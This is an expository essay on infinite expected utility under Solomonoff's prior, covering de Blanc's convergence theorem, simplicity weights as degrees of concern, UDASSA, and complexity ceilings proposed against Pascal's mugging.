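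### Why unbounded utility breaks the sum

Many people think value has no upper limit, for example because every additional happy life adds as much as the one before. An agent with an unbounded utility function and a universal prior cannot compare its actions by expected utility, because the sum that defines expected utility doesn't converge.

A short argument shows the problem. Consider the hypothesis that the world is the first one, in some fixed order of search, with a utility above n². If utility is computable and unbounded, a program can carry out this search for any n. The program consists of a fixed part of c bits and n itself in the self-delimiting code used earlier, about log n + 2 log log n + 1 bits. Its weight is therefore about 2^-c / (2n × (log n)²), and it contributes at least

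2^-c × n / (2 × (log n)²)

to the expected utility. Apart from the factor 2^-c, this is about 1,300 when n is 2^20 and about 340 million when n is 2^40. The contributions keep growing, so the sum has no finite value.

*The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* gives a more vivid version. A program with all the agent's observations so far written into it first reproduces them, then simulates one long, happy life m^^^m times, in the arrow notation used earlier for Pascal's mugging. The part that reproduces the observations may be enormous, but its length doesn't depend on m, and specifying m takes only about log m bits. Evidence can't rule the program out, because it matches all the observations by construction.

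No ordinary increase in how severely the prior penalises length will help, as De Blanc (2007) proves in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*.

In his model, the agent chooses a whole number k, the world returns a whole number h(k), and the agent receives the utility U(h(k)). After testing a finite number of inputs, the agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that agrees with the results. These probabilities must have a computable positive lower bound, but the prior itself doesn't have to be computable. The weights 2^-K qualify, because writing out a program's number in a self-delimiting code gives an upper bound on K and hence a lower bound on 2^-K. Weights that shrink far faster also qualify, such as 2^-n for the nth program.

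De Blanc's theorem states that, under these conditions, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. The "if" part is easy to prove, since a weighted average of bounded numbers always converges. The "only if" part takes three steps.

Given a numbering of all programs, including those that never halt, and an untested input k, let B(x) be the largest output that any program numbered up to x gives for k. B resembles the Busy Beaver function, which gives the most that halting programs of each size can produce. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. To see why, suppose that some computable function exceeded B from some point on. Adding a constant to it would give a computable function F that always exceeds B. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own number, so some program, numbered p, outputs F(p) for every input.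 But then B(p) is at least F(p), which contradicts the assumption that F always exceeds B.

Each program n can be turned into a hypothesis that agrees with all the tests so far. For any other input, the hypothesis runs program n on k and returns the first number whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the program's output. This hypothesis is itself a program, and G(n) is its number. A computer can find G(n) by rewriting the code of program n without running it, so G(n) is computable even if program n never halts.

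Let q(x) be the largest reciprocal, rounded up, of the lower bounds on the probabilities of G(0), G(1), and so on up to G(x). This function is computable, so B(x) is at least q(x) for infinitely many x. For each such x, the hypothesis corresponding to the program that outputs B(x) has a utility of at least B(x) in absolute value and a probability of at least 1/q(x), so its term in the sum is at least 1 in absolute value. The series has infinitely many such terms, so it cannot converge.

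Comparing two actions by the difference in their utilities under each hypothesis doesn't help either. A slightly longer program can assign the enormous utility to one action and none to the other, so the differences also grow without limit. Discounting the future doesn't help because the world in this model responds only once, and the terms grow from one hypothesis to the next rather than over time.

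*A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?* attempts to refute the theorem by assigning a prior of 3/4^i to the ith world, whose utility is at most 2^i. Expected utility is then at most 3, although utility is unbounded. The attempt fails, as its author accepted in the discussion, because the agent cannot choose which worlds to consider. It must assign some probability to every computable function that fits the observations, including one in which the laws of physics fail on a single day.

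A commenter there argues that it is easy to "oversell" the theorem because it rests on an odd requirement: the floor must return a number for every program, even when nobody knows whether the program halts and therefore counts as a hypothesis. The commenter is right that the theorem depends on this requirement, but the universal prior meets it, so the theorem still applies to an agent that uses that prior.

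*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and compares whole policies, as AIXI does. If utility is unbounded above in a way that a program can verify, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If it is unbounded both above and below, the expected utility is undefined. Learning doesn't help, because a deterministic hypothesis that fits all the evidence never becomes less probable than it was at the start. AIXI avoids this problem because its discounted rewards have a finite total, and Wyeth and Hutter's version does so because its continuous utilities are bounded.

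### Ways out

The simplest remedy, as de Blanc remarks, is to bound utility, but this leads to a kind of extreme caution. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure thing for a chance, however tiny, of something enormously better. A timid theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

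Bounded utility leads to timidity. Suppose that n happy lives have a utility of n/(n + 10^10), which never reaches 1. A trillion lives then have a utility of about 0.9901. A 99% chance of 10^100 lives has an expected utility of just under 0.99, so the agent prefers the certain trillion, giving up a chance at 10^88 times as many lives to avoid a 1% risk.

A bound can also be too high to help much. If utility counts lives up to a limit of 10^100, the sum converges, but a hypothesis that predicts 10^100 lives still contributes more than one that predicts a single life unless its description is more than 332 bits longer. The agent can compare its actions, but far-fetched hypotheses may still determine which one it chooses. To be useful, the bound has to be low enough to make the agent noticeably timid.

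Another remedy is to leave some hypotheses out. The failed counterexample shows that this works, since the sum converges for the worlds it selects. But a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the agent sees. An agent that excluded very large populations in advance would never come to believe in one, even if it met the members one by one. It would also need to justify its cutoff, and Solomonoff's prior appealed to people partly because it has no such cutoff.

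De Blanc also suggests an uncomputable utility function, such as one that values a sequence of percepts by its Kolmogorov complexity. This gives a finite expected utility under a prior such as 2^-n but not under the exact weights 2^-K, because Tadaki (2008) proves in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* that the sum of K(s) × 2^-K(s) over all strings s is infinite. In any case, an agent with an uncomputable utility function could not work out how good an outcome is, even with a complete description of it.

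De Blanc's 2009 theorem assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. He calls this perhaps his most questionable assumption and compares it to supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves. Without the assumption, the theorem no longer applies, but the program that simulates m^^^m happy lives causes the same divergence for an agent that cares about those lives, whether or not it ever perceives them.

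That leaves a prior that falls faster than any computable floor allows, as the theorem requires. One way to get such a prior is to divide each hypothesis's probability by the largest utility it offers. Each term in the sum is then no larger than the original weight, so the sum converges. The theorem doesn't apply, because computing a floor for this prior would require knowing which programs halt.

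*The trouble with unbounded utility functions* mentions a more principled version called a leverage penalty. If only one of the N people in a world can decide the fate of all the others, the chance of being that person is about 1/N. The penalty cancels the size of the promised benefit, but only if the agent might have been any one of the beneficiaries. A story about vast numbers of beings who feel but never make decisions could avoid the penalty, unless such beings don't count morally.

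Either penalty makes large claims very hard to establish. An agent that divides by the number of lives needs about 332 extra bits of evidence before it takes a claim about 10^100 lives as seriously as an equally complex claim about one. For 3^^^3 lives, no evidence that could fit in the observable universe would be enough. A further drawback of dividing by utility is that two agents with the same evidence and reference machine will disagree about the world if they have different values, because their weights express their values as well as their beliefs.

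## Simplicity as degree of concern

Values in the weights are a problem only if the weights are meant to be beliefs. An agent can instead use 2^-K to measure how much it cares about a world, rather than how likely that world is.

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, the cryptographer Wei Dai considers four interpretations of the weights on possible worlds. If only one world is real, the weights could be beliefs about which one it is. If all are real, they could be beliefs about which one the agent is in, or degrees of the agent's concern for each. Some worlds could also be more real than others, with the weights measuring how real each one is. Dai finds something arbitrary in every interpretation. An agent that has observed nothing should be totally ignorant, yet any particular set of weights contains information with no obvious origin, such as the choice of reference machine. He leans towards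 interpreting the weights as degrees of concern because people are allowed to have arbitrary values, though he admits that this may only add another hard problem about values.

### How someone could come to care about simplicity

A thought experiment about the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple fixed rule, makes the idea less strange. Creatures evolve from one simple starting pattern and build a civilisation, and a computer simulates their history up to the moment when a weapon threatens to wipe them out. Someone who will never learn the result can still hope that the creatures survive. The hope needn't end if the computer's owners cancel the simulation, because the rule and the starting pattern still determine what would happen next. If the rule instead needed millions of bits to state, that person might still hope, but less strongly, because a rich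 world seems more valuable when it grows from something simple.

The argument also needs the premise that no fact makes some possible worlds more real than others. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that every mathematical structure exists, and the premise adds that there is no measure of how much each one exists. A person who accepts this and shares the hopes in the story cares about every possible world, and more about the simpler ones, but has no separate probabilities to combine with those preferences.

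Most of the argument depends on that premise about reality, which the story does not support. Without it, a person could share every hope in the story and still consider those hopes negligible compared with preferences about things that really exist. The premise does remove the puzzle of why we find ourselves in an orderly world if complicated worlds are just as real as simple ones. Calling this an enormous coincidence presupposes a probability measure over worlds, and under the premise, no such measure exists.

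### Why the choices come out the same

An agent with concern weights scores a policy by

sum over worlds w of 2^-K(w) × U(result of the policy in w).

Someone who believes in the universal prior uses the same sum but calls the weight a probability. Only the product of weight and utility affects the choice, so halving a world's weight and doubling every utility in it would not change how the agent acts. The weight replaces the probability, so the agent doesn't penalise complexity twice.

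Suppose that two programs fit everything an engineer has seen. A 300-bit program applies the usual laws throughout, while a 310-bit program makes steel lose its strength tomorrow. An engineer who treats simplicity weights as probabilities thinks the usual laws are 1,024 times as probable. An engineer who treats them as degrees of concern thinks both worlds exist and cares 1,024 times as much about the simpler one. If reinforcing a bridge lowers utility by 1 unit in either world, both engineers will do it only if it prevents a loss of more than 1,025 units in the world where steel fails. Reinterpreting the weights doesn't remove the divergence that unbounded utility causes, because the weighted sum of utilities is the same.

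An agent with concern weights also acts as if it learns, although its weights never change. What it does after seeing rain normally affects only the worlds in which it sees rain. The other worlds add the same amount to the value of every option, so they don't affect its choice. The weights of the remaining worlds have the same ratios as the believer's updated probabilities.

This fails if the agent's response to rain also affects worlds where it sees sunshine, for instance if someone there has predicted the response. Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) handles such cases by using the original weights to choose a whole policy in advance. Dai regards ordinary updating as an approximation to UDT that works in most situations, which gives him another reason to interpret the weights as concern.

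A similar approach works for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Every result of a measurement occurs on some branch, so an agent that knows this has nothing to be uncertain about. It can still care about some branches more than others, and use those degrees of concern in place of probabilities when it chooses what to do.

### What changes when the weights are values

A commenter on Dai's essay asks why anyone should favour simple worlds if the choice is free, since it would be more pleasant to care only about worlds where everything turns out well. Dai replies that people do care about other worlds too, and that they don't choose to care only about the good ones for the same reason that they don't assign infinite utility to everything. He asks whether the commenter, if convinced that all possible worlds are real, would put all their money into lottery tickets. If not, the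 commenter already cares more about simple worlds.

Dai's answer explains why most people won't become wishful thinkers, but it doesn't show that wishful thinking is a mistake. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi thinks that someone who gives a 50% probability to Bigfoot standing in the next room must be wrong in some important sense. But on the concern view, that person may just care a great deal about worlds with Bigfoot in them.

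The same freedom makes concern weights hard to refute. Suppose that two groups of physicists measure simplicity differently and therefore prepare for different results from a new collider. If the weights are beliefs, the group that prepared for the wrong result made a bad prediction, but if they are degrees of concern, that group can say that it made no prediction and has turned out to be in a world it cares less about.

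The concern view also conflicts with what many people value. A world could be exactly like ours except that one day everyone hears a bell and a voice that speaks a single sentence. If the event takes 500 bits to describe, this world's weight is 2^-500 (about 3 × 10^-151) times the weight of ours. Someone who treats the weights as probabilities can call the event extremely improbable and still hold that the people who hear the voice matter as much as anyone, but someone who treats the weights as degrees of concern must hold that they hardly matter. Both will act alike, but if the weights are the agent's values, a strong feeling that these people matter is direct evidence that the weights are wrong.

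One defence of these weights is that they follow from treating every input to the machine equally. Of the 2^40 possible 40-bit inputs, 2^30 begin with a given 10-bit program and 2^10 begin with a given 30-bit program. An agent that gives each input equal concern therefore gives the 10-bit program's world about a million times as much concern as the 30-bit program's. On this account, people with simpler physics get more weight in total because there are more copies of them, and no individual counts for less because of their physics. But the machine never reads the extra bits, so the copies are identical, and it is doubtful that identical lives add value. The number of copies also depends on the choice of machine.

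Dai's later position is weaker and easier to defend. In the discussion of *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, Kosoy's essay on agents that care about all possible universes, Dai suggests that the universal prior may only limit how much a finite being can care about a world. If a program of b bits can approximate a pattern of concern from below, that pattern gives any world w a weight of at most about 2^b × 2^-K(w). This limit is loose, because someone whose values take more than 500 bits to describe could care as much about the world with the voice as about the ordinary one, and human values probably take far more than 500 bits.

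Another objection comes from evolution. Bacteria adapt to their own environment, not to a mixture of all possible environments, and there was no selection pressure for minds that start again from a universal prior. A defender can answer that caring about worlds without any counterpart of oneself doesn't affect one's decisions, so selection wouldn't remove the preference. But this only explains how such a preference could survive, not why anyone would have it.

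### From worlds to observers

A weight on worlds doesn't determine how to divide concern among the people in one world. UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption", extends the weight to observer-moments. According to *UDASSA*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, Dai first proposed the theory on a mailing list, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano apparently reinvented it in 2011.

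The programmer Hal Finney describes the theory in *Summary of UDASSA*. The universal distribution is Solomonoff's prior, applied here to every pattern of information. The self-selection assumption then tells you to regard your present moment of experience as a random draw from all observer-moments, according to those weights. Finney suspects that the shortest programs for moments like ours have two parts, one that generates a universe and one that finds the observer in it. The weight is then roughly

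2^-(length of the world program + length of the address).

The two-part program may be shorter because a brain contains so much data. Leuenberger, in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, cites an estimate of human memory in the petabyte range, or about 10^16 bits. A program that wrote out a brain's contents directly would need about that many bits. Picking one place out of 10^100 takes only about 332 bits, and the laws of physics may not take many more.

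The two parts may not be fully separate. For example, a program could reuse its code for the laws of physics as a set of coordinates, and anyone living at those coordinates would have a very short address.

Finney's distribution also gives weight to tables and to the number 3, so it seems to allow that you might be one of them. He compares only patterns similar to our own in nature and complexity. An agent that treats the weights as degrees of concern has less need of this restriction, because a table has no welfare to care about.

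### The price of an address

We can number the observers in a world 1, 2, 3 and so on, and use each observer's number as its address. In the self-delimiting code from earlier, a typical number n takes somewhat more than log n bits. A number with a pattern can take far fewer. The program for 2^100 contains only the number 100, which takes about 13 bits, and an instruction to raise 2 to that power, for which the table allows 20 bits.

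| Observer | Address in bits |
|---|---|
| Typical, near number 1,000,000 | 30 |
| Typical, near number 10,000,000 | 33 |
| Number 2^100 exactly | 33 |
| Typical, near number 2^100 | 114 |

Observer 2^100 therefore has about the same weight as the ten-millionth observer and about 2^81 times the weight of a typical neighbour.

These unequal weights have an advantage when the population is infinite. Infinitely many people can't have equal positive weights with a finite total, but the weights of their addresses sum to at most 1. Suppose that a coin toss creates a million people if it lands heads and infinitely many if it lands tails. Someone who favours worlds in proportion to the number of observers will be certain that the coin landed tails. Under UDASSA, the people after the first million add only a few per cent to the weight of tails, so the odds stay close to even.

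The addresses may also help with Boltzmann brains. In a universe that lasts long enough, random fluctuations might produce far more momentary brains with false memories than evolution produces real ones. But picking out one of N such brains takes about log N bits, so their combined weight doesn't grow in proportion to N. They are like copies of *Hamlet* scattered through a library of every possible book. An evolved brain is more like a copy on a pedestal in the entrance hall, which has a much shorter address, "the book on the pedestal."

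### Copies and privileged places

Finney says that making more copies of an observer-moment raises its weight. The theory gives a weight even when it is unclear how many copies there are. Suppose that a mind runs on a computer two atoms thick, which then splits into two computers one atom thick. If an address works by pointing to a layer of atoms, there are two addresses both before and after the split, so the total weight stays the same. Thicker wires would have more layers and therefore more weight, so a simulated person should pay for them, although they would feel no difference. But if the shortest address is something like "the computer in this room", the thickness of the wires does not affect the weight.

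Giving more weight to people with simpler addresses also distorts ordinary decisions. If the address is a room number, a person in room 10 has about 40 times the weight of a person in room 100. Such an agent would choose 1 unit of pleasure for the person in room 10 over preventing 39 units of harm to the person in room 100, even if the two were alike in every way that normally matters morally. Anyone could also raise their own weight by building the world's tallest monument and standing beside it, though they would lose the added weight once someone else built a taller one.

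Treating the weights as probabilities is no better. Suppose you wake once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking, and room 2's address is two bits longer, so it gets a quarter of room 1's weight. If the weights are probabilities, you should be 80% confident of being in room 1 each time you wake. Each time, someone offers you a bet that wins $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2. The bet's expected value is 0.8 × $30 − 0.2 × $70 = $10, so you accept both times and lose $40 overall.

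Another difficulty is that nobody knows which addresses are shortest. Ten people might be in a row of rooms numbered with primes from left to right, with hats that get larger from right to left. Their weights depend on which of these features allows the shortest program for locating each person. An agent that doesn't know could treat the ten people equally, but then the simplicity weights make no difference.

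King and Ravid explain in *UDASSA* that the theory can't differ from any rival sampling rule by more than a factor that depends on the rival's complexity. This bound gives little protection here, because if a rule that treats all the rooms alike takes 50 bits to describe, a person can still get as little as 2^-50 of the weight that the rule would give them.

### Why Dai gave up the theory

Dai later abandoned UDASSA in favour of UDT. In *udt2 and against ud assa*, he imagines that a mad scientist has uploaded him into a computer and rolls a fair ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, the scientist makes 90 more copies of him, all running identically. Dai must say whether the die landed on 0, and if he is right, the scientist will support his family. Self-selection gives a probability of 91/100 that it did, since 91 of the 100 possible copies are in that world. Dai would still answer "no", because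 his family then gets support in nine worlds instead of one.

A commenter there doubts the figure of 91/100. Picking out one of 91 copies takes about 6.5 extra bits. If every copy's address is that much longer, the copies' combined weight equals one person's, and the probability falls to 1/10. Other commenters accept 91/100 but agree with Dai's answer, because the family is paid once per world, not once per copy. The decision then depends on the weight of the outcomes Dai cares about, not on the observer's probability. If a correct answer earned each copy a pleasant hour instead, the number of copies would matter again.

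Matolcsi finds a similar dependence on values in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she forgets each waking. Each time she wakes, she chooses between a chocolate if the coin landed heads and a chocolate with an independent chance p. If eating two chocolates that she will forget is twice as good as eating one, she is indifferent at p = 1/3. If eating two is no better than eating one, she is indifferent at about p = 0.382. Her apparent probability of heads therefore depends on how she values a repeated experience.

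Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, adds objections to the universal distribution. There are infinitely many universal machines to choose from. Computation also covers only a small part of mathematics, and Dai sees no way to be sure that uncomputable structures don't exist. He tried weighting each set by the length of its description in a formal set theory, but then he had to choose the theory, and some structures might not be sets. Once he had dropped the idea of sampling observers, he no longer needed an objective measure, and the weights could express how much he cared about outcomes. He also worried that people might program UDASSA into an AI, which would then reject uncomputable phenomena regardless of the evidence.

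### Weights between minds

Under UDASSA, a person's weight is the same whoever is doing the weighing. Leuenberger proposes a weight that depends on both parties. He assumes that a universal machine with a random program prints a sequence of mind-states, each a record of one brain at one time. An agent knows its present state a but not where a occurs in the sequence, so it weights the possible positions by their simplicity. The weight w(b|a) is the expected number of times that another state b occurs, with the same discount on positions. The value of being in state a is

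V(a) = sum over b of w(b|a) × u(b).

The weight w(b|a) is high when a helps to describe b, because programs that print both a and b contribute to it. Leuenberger derives that, up to a constant factor, w(b|a) equals 2^-K(b|a), where K(b|a) is the length of the shortest program that outputs b when given a. If the shortest program that computes your state tomorrow from your present state is 1,000 bits long, and the shortest one that computes a stranger's state tomorrow from your present state is 1,010 bits long, the stranger's pleasure tomorrow counts about a thousandth as much as yours.

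Leuenberger hopes to settle the dispute between egoism and utilitarianism by comparing the average weight that people should give to other people's future states with the average weight they should give to their own. If the ratio is close to zero, egoism is more rational, and if it is close to one, utilitarianism is. You could use a similar ratio to decide whether to step into a teleporter, by comparing the weight of your state after the trip with its weight if you had stayed at home.

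No one can yet calculate these ratios, as Leuenberger acknowledges. The constant factor is a more serious problem, because an error of only ten bits would change a ratio of 1 to about 0.001. Leuenberger argues that the ratios stay roughly the same whether one describes brains molecule by molecule or as networks, but he uses approximations without saying how large their errors are.

He also applies the theory to the idea that we live in a simulation. Suppose that there are 1,000 simulated people for each biological one, but that extracting a mind from a computer takes ten more bits than extracting one from a brain. The chance of being simulated is then 1,000/(1,000 + 1,024), or about 49%, instead of more than 99.9%.

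The same reasoning leads Leuenberger to suggest that people could build artificial minds on hardware that makes them very hard to locate, and then exploit them freely because their weight would be close to zero. He would grant artificial minds rights until someone had built such hardware and calculated its effect. But he gives no good reason to think that a mind suffers less because its location takes longer to describe, so this conclusion counts heavily against weighting minds this way.

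### Weights over time

Simplicity can also determine how much an agent discounts future times. Leuenberger uses Hutter's suggestion of giving step t a weight of 2^-K(t). Kosoy arrives at much the same discount without choosing it.

*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* models a universe as an infinite string of bits, and the agent maximises a bounded utility under Solomonoff's prior. Kosoy's example is an agent that values gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid in the Game of Life. The agent looks for stretches of the string that a fixed code translates into cells obeying the game's rule, and it values the gliders there, without assuming that it lives in the Game of Life itself. Changing the code changes the expected values only by a bounded factor. Kosoy thinks that human values have a similar form, with an inborn model of people and emotions in place of the game, so they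 would extend to brain emulations as well as biological humans.

Suppose the agent values only what happens near the beginning of a string. If a program generates a universe, a program about K(t) bits longer can generate the same universe and discard everything before step t. Events far in the future of the first universe are then at the beginning of the second, which has about 2^-K(t) times the weight of the first. The agent therefore cares about the distant future, even though its utility function depends only on the beginning of each string.

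This discount falls very slowly. If the self-delimiting code stands in for K, the combined weight of all steps after t shrinks in proportion to 1/log t. Moving t from a million to 10^100 reduces that weight by a factor of about 17. By comparison, with an ordinary discount of 1% per step, all steps after step 10,000 together have about 2 × 10^-44 of the total weight.

The discount is also very uneven. Step 2^100 has about 2^81 times the weight of a typical step near it, so an agent would work very hard to hold a celebration at exactly that step. Dai objects in the discussion that he sees no reason to care much more about the moment 3^^^3 seconds after the beginning than about other moments that are similarly remote. Kosoy replies that if reality consists of machines running random programs, more of their outputs begin at times that are easy to specify. Kosoy adds that without some penalty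 for remote places, Boltzmann brains would dominate the agent's utility.

Dai agrees that some penalty is necessary but doesn't agree that it has to be this one. A machine whose output starts at 3^^^3 seconds still has to compute all the earlier seconds, and if those hidden computations count too, the favoured moment loses most of its advantage. Kosoy concedes that it may be best to treat only the product of utility and weight as meaningful, so that changing the machine amounts to changing the utility function. But a computable utility function can't cancel the extra weight of easily described times.

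### Spreading concern over several weightings

An agent can divide its concern among several weightings and cap the utility it can get from each. Suppose it gives 2% of its concern to a weighting that spreads over all of space and time, with a small discount for later times. Filling all of space and time with happy life is then worth 0.02. An action that raises the filled share, by weight, from 0.002 to 0.003 is worth 0.001 × 0.02, or 0.00002. If astronomers discover that there are a hundred times as many stars as they thought, this weighting can still contribute at most 0.02, so it can't overwhelm the others.

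Such an agent can start out caring very little about simplicity and still behave normally. Suppose it gives 0.1% of its concern to mathematically simple worlds and the rest to others, such as dramatic or beautiful ones. Its policy might include carrying a sword if it sees dragons. When it sees no dragons and finds that everything falls at the same rate, its actions have little effect on the dramatic worlds, except in the unlikely case that the best way to influence them is through a world of simple laws. If it gives that case a probability of 0.1%, then cuts this to a quarter because the case is far-fetched, about 99.9% × 0.1% × 1/4, or 0.025%, of its total concern is for other worlds that its actions can still affect. The 0.1% for simple worlds is then four fifths of the 0.125% that its actions can still affect.

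This explains why an agent might act as if the world were simple without having valued simplicity from the start. But the result depends heavily on a guess about the chance of influencing the other worlds through a simple one. If that chance were 1% instead of 0.1%, the simple worlds would account for only about 29% of the concern at stake.

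## Complexity as a limit on utility

An agent can also keep its simplicity weights as probabilities and use an outcome's complexity to limit how good or bad it can be. Under this complexity ceiling, an outcome can have a utility of 1,000 units, positive or negative, only if its shortest description is at least about 1,000 bits long. The LessWrong user komponisto proposed this in 2010 as an answer to Pascal's mugging, the problem of tiny chances of vast payoffs.

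### Why a huge number with a short name defeats the prior

In the 2007 LessWrong essay that named the problem, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who demands five dollars from an agent. The stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if the agent refuses. Even 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with more than seven trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is 3^^^(3^^^3).

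The threat is more complex than it sounds, because a program for it has to specify a larger world, the stranger's connection to that world and a motive. If all this takes a million bits and the number 3^^^^3 takes 50 more, the prior probability is 2^-1,000,050, or about 10^-301,045. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by this fraction removes about 301,045 digits from a number with far too many digits to write out, so the expected number of deaths is still unimaginably large. If the agent still refuses, the stranger can make the number far larger by adding another arrow, which takes only a few more bits.

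A large number causes this trouble only if it involves at least two exponentiations, because the complexity penalty involves one. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky grants that an agent can dismiss an offer to save 10^100 lives if the full story takes more than 332 bits. To dismiss an offer of 10^(10^100) lives in the same way, the agent would have to claim that the story takes more than 10^100 bits, which is absurd for something a stranger can say in one breath.

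A common reply is that the stranger is just as likely to kill the people if the agent pays, so the two possibilities cancel. Yudkowsky answers that they would have to cancel almost exactly. The stranger's words are at least slightly better evidence for one possibility than for the other, and with 3^^^^3 lives at stake, even a tiny difference in probability outweighs everything else the agent cares about.

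### From identical lives to a ceiling

The proposal in *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging* grew out of a suggestion by Michael Vassar that any number of identical lives has the same utility as one. Nobody could then threaten 3^^^^3 deaths that all count, because there aren't that many different ways to be human. If a brain's contents take 10^16 bits, there are at most 2^(10^16) different brains, or about 10^(3 × 10^15).

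That limit is too high to stop a mugging. A short program can run through every string of 10^16 bits and simulate each one that describes a working brain. A stranger's threat against all possible people therefore has a short description, even though it covers a vast number of different lives. In Nick Tarleton's version, the stranger doesn't mention lives but promises 3^^^^3 units of whatever is bad under the agent's own utility function.

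Komponisto generalises Vassar's suggestion to cover Tarleton's version by letting a scenario's utility grow only as fast as its complexity, however many people it contains. Describing N copies of a life takes about K(one) + K(N) bits, the complexity of one life plus that of the number, so copying a life 3^^^^3 times raises the ceiling on utility by only about 50 units. If coin tosses determine the details of N separate lives, the description grows roughly in proportion to N, and so does the ceiling. The collection of all possible people has a low ceiling because a short program generates it.

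Under this rule, the stranger's original threat is worth at most about a million units and has a probability of 2^-1,000,050. No single outcome can contribute more than K × 2^-K to the expected utility, and this limit shrinks quickly as K grows.

Komponisto thinks the mugging seems compelling because people treat 3^^^^3 units of harm as if it were as simple as the number, which ignores how complex human values are. A commenter objects that calling human values complex normally means that nobody can state concisely what people want, and that this doesn't make a record of how well they are doing hard to compress. The objection seems right to me, because a very repetitive world can still score very badly by a complicated standard.

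### The program that searches for a terrible outcome

Dai replied that a short program can find an outcome as bad as the stranger promises. The program generates every possible scenario in turn, uses a simulation of your brain to rate each one, and stops at the first one rated −3^^^^3. Its length is about K(your brain) + K(3^^^^3) bits, or 10^16 + 50 bits with the figures above, which is far less than 3^^^^3.

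Komponisto doubted that an unenhanced human brain would give any scenario such a rating. He then objected that the search works only if the brain can compute the utilities. It can't do this if utility depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute. Dai accepted that his argument failed.

Dai's search nevertheless shows that a computable utility function can obey the ceiling only if it is bounded. Suppose that a program of b bits computes the utilities. The first outcome the search finds with utility above n can be described in about b + K(n) bits, so the ceiling allows that utility only if n is at most about b + K(n). If b is 10^16, K(n) is at most about 66 bits for n near 10^16, so no utility can be much higher than 10^16 units. An agent that can compute its own utilities therefore has a fixed upper bound on them, set roughly by the length of its program.

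An agent cannot compute its utilities if they are unbounded but limited by each outcome's complexity. Another commenter considered this a massive problem. Komponisto replied that probabilities based on complexity are also uncomputable.

### Units, paperclips and planets

Another objection is that the rule compares utility directly with bits, although the two have different units. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten doesn't change its choices, so the comparison seems meaningless. A commenter repaired the rule by requiring only that, for some constant α, every outcome's utility is below α times its complexity. If all the utilities are multiplied by ten, the rule still holds with an α ten times as large.

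The repair does not specify how large α should be. If losing five dollars lowers utility by one unit, a single outcome outweighs that loss only if α × K × 2^-K exceeds 1. For a 100-bit outcome, α would have to exceed about 10^28. This allows a wide range of values for α, but an agent with a large enough α is as easy to mug as before.

The rule doesn't suit every set of values. An agent that cares only about the number of paperclips doesn't mind if they are identical, and 3^^^^3 identical paperclips take only slightly more bits to describe than one. Its utility function exceeds the ceiling, so it remains vulnerable. One commenter saw this as an advantage because the ceiling could serve as a test to rule out dangerous AI systems. But a paperclip maximiser could pass the test if its utility grew slowly enough with the number of paperclips, and it would still turn everything into paperclips.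 Komponisto agreed that meeting the ceiling is at most a necessary condition for a safe AI.

Another commenter questioned even that, arguing that if people's real values exceed the ceiling, there is nothing wrong with an AI that exceeds it for them. Komponisto replied that people's values stay below the ceiling, since people don't pay muggers. This is weak evidence, because people might refuse if they think the mugger is lying or if they ignore tiny probabilities.

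Dai's second attempt uses 3^^^^3 identical copies of a utopian planet and 3^^^^3 copies of a slightly worse but still good one. Pressing a button turns X of the better planets into copies of the worse one, where X is a random number with 10^100 digits. Specifying X takes about 3.3 × 10^100 bits, so pressing the button raises the upper limit on utility while making the world worse. Komponisto replied that complexity only limits utility, and that making planets worse never raises utility, even when it raises the limit.

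The reply is consistent, but it means the agent can hardly care about most of the planets. Before anyone presses the button, the world's utility has a low ceiling, set by the descriptions of two planets and a short name for the number of planets. If good planets have positive utility, X downgrades together can't lower utility by more than this ceiling, so on average each one lowers it by almost nothing.

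The same reasoning applies to copies of a good life. If more copies are never worse, then any number of copies up to 3^^^^3 is worth at most K(one) + 50, the ceiling for 3^^^^3 copies. If one life takes 10^16 bits to describe, the agent could assign one unit of utility to each of the first 10^16 copies, but it would then have to be almost indifferent to all the others up to 3^^^^3.

### When utility reaches the ceiling

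The ceiling keeps each outcome's contribution small, but there are infinitely many outcomes. Suppose an outcome x has utility f(K(x)) and prior weight 2^-K(x), where f is a computable function that starts at zero, never decreases and has no upper limit. The simplest case is f(k) = k, where every outcome has the highest utility the ceiling allows.

Consider only the outcomes that are n bits long. There are fewer than 2^(n−1) programs of n−2 bits or less, so more than half of the 2^n outcomes have a complexity of at least n−1 and a utility of at least f(n−1). A program can print any of them if it contains n and the outcome itself, so K(x) is at most n + K(n) + c for some constant c, and the weight is at least 2^-(n + K(n) + c). More than 2^(n−1) outcomes therefore have at least this weight and at least this utility, and together they contribute at least

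f(n−1) × 2^-(K(n) + c + 1).

The penalty now depends on K(n) instead of n, and some enormous numbers have short names. For each whole number j, let n_j be the smallest n for which f(n−1) is at least 4^j. A program can find n_j from j, so K(n_j) is at most log j + 2 log log j plus a constant. The outcomes of length n_j then contribute at least

2^-C × 4^j / (2j × (log j)²)

for some constant C. Apart from the factor 2^-C, this is about 4,750 when j is 10 and about 1.5 billion when j is 20. The contributions grow without limit, so the expected utility is infinite. A slower f, such as one that grows like log log k, only makes the lengths n_j larger.

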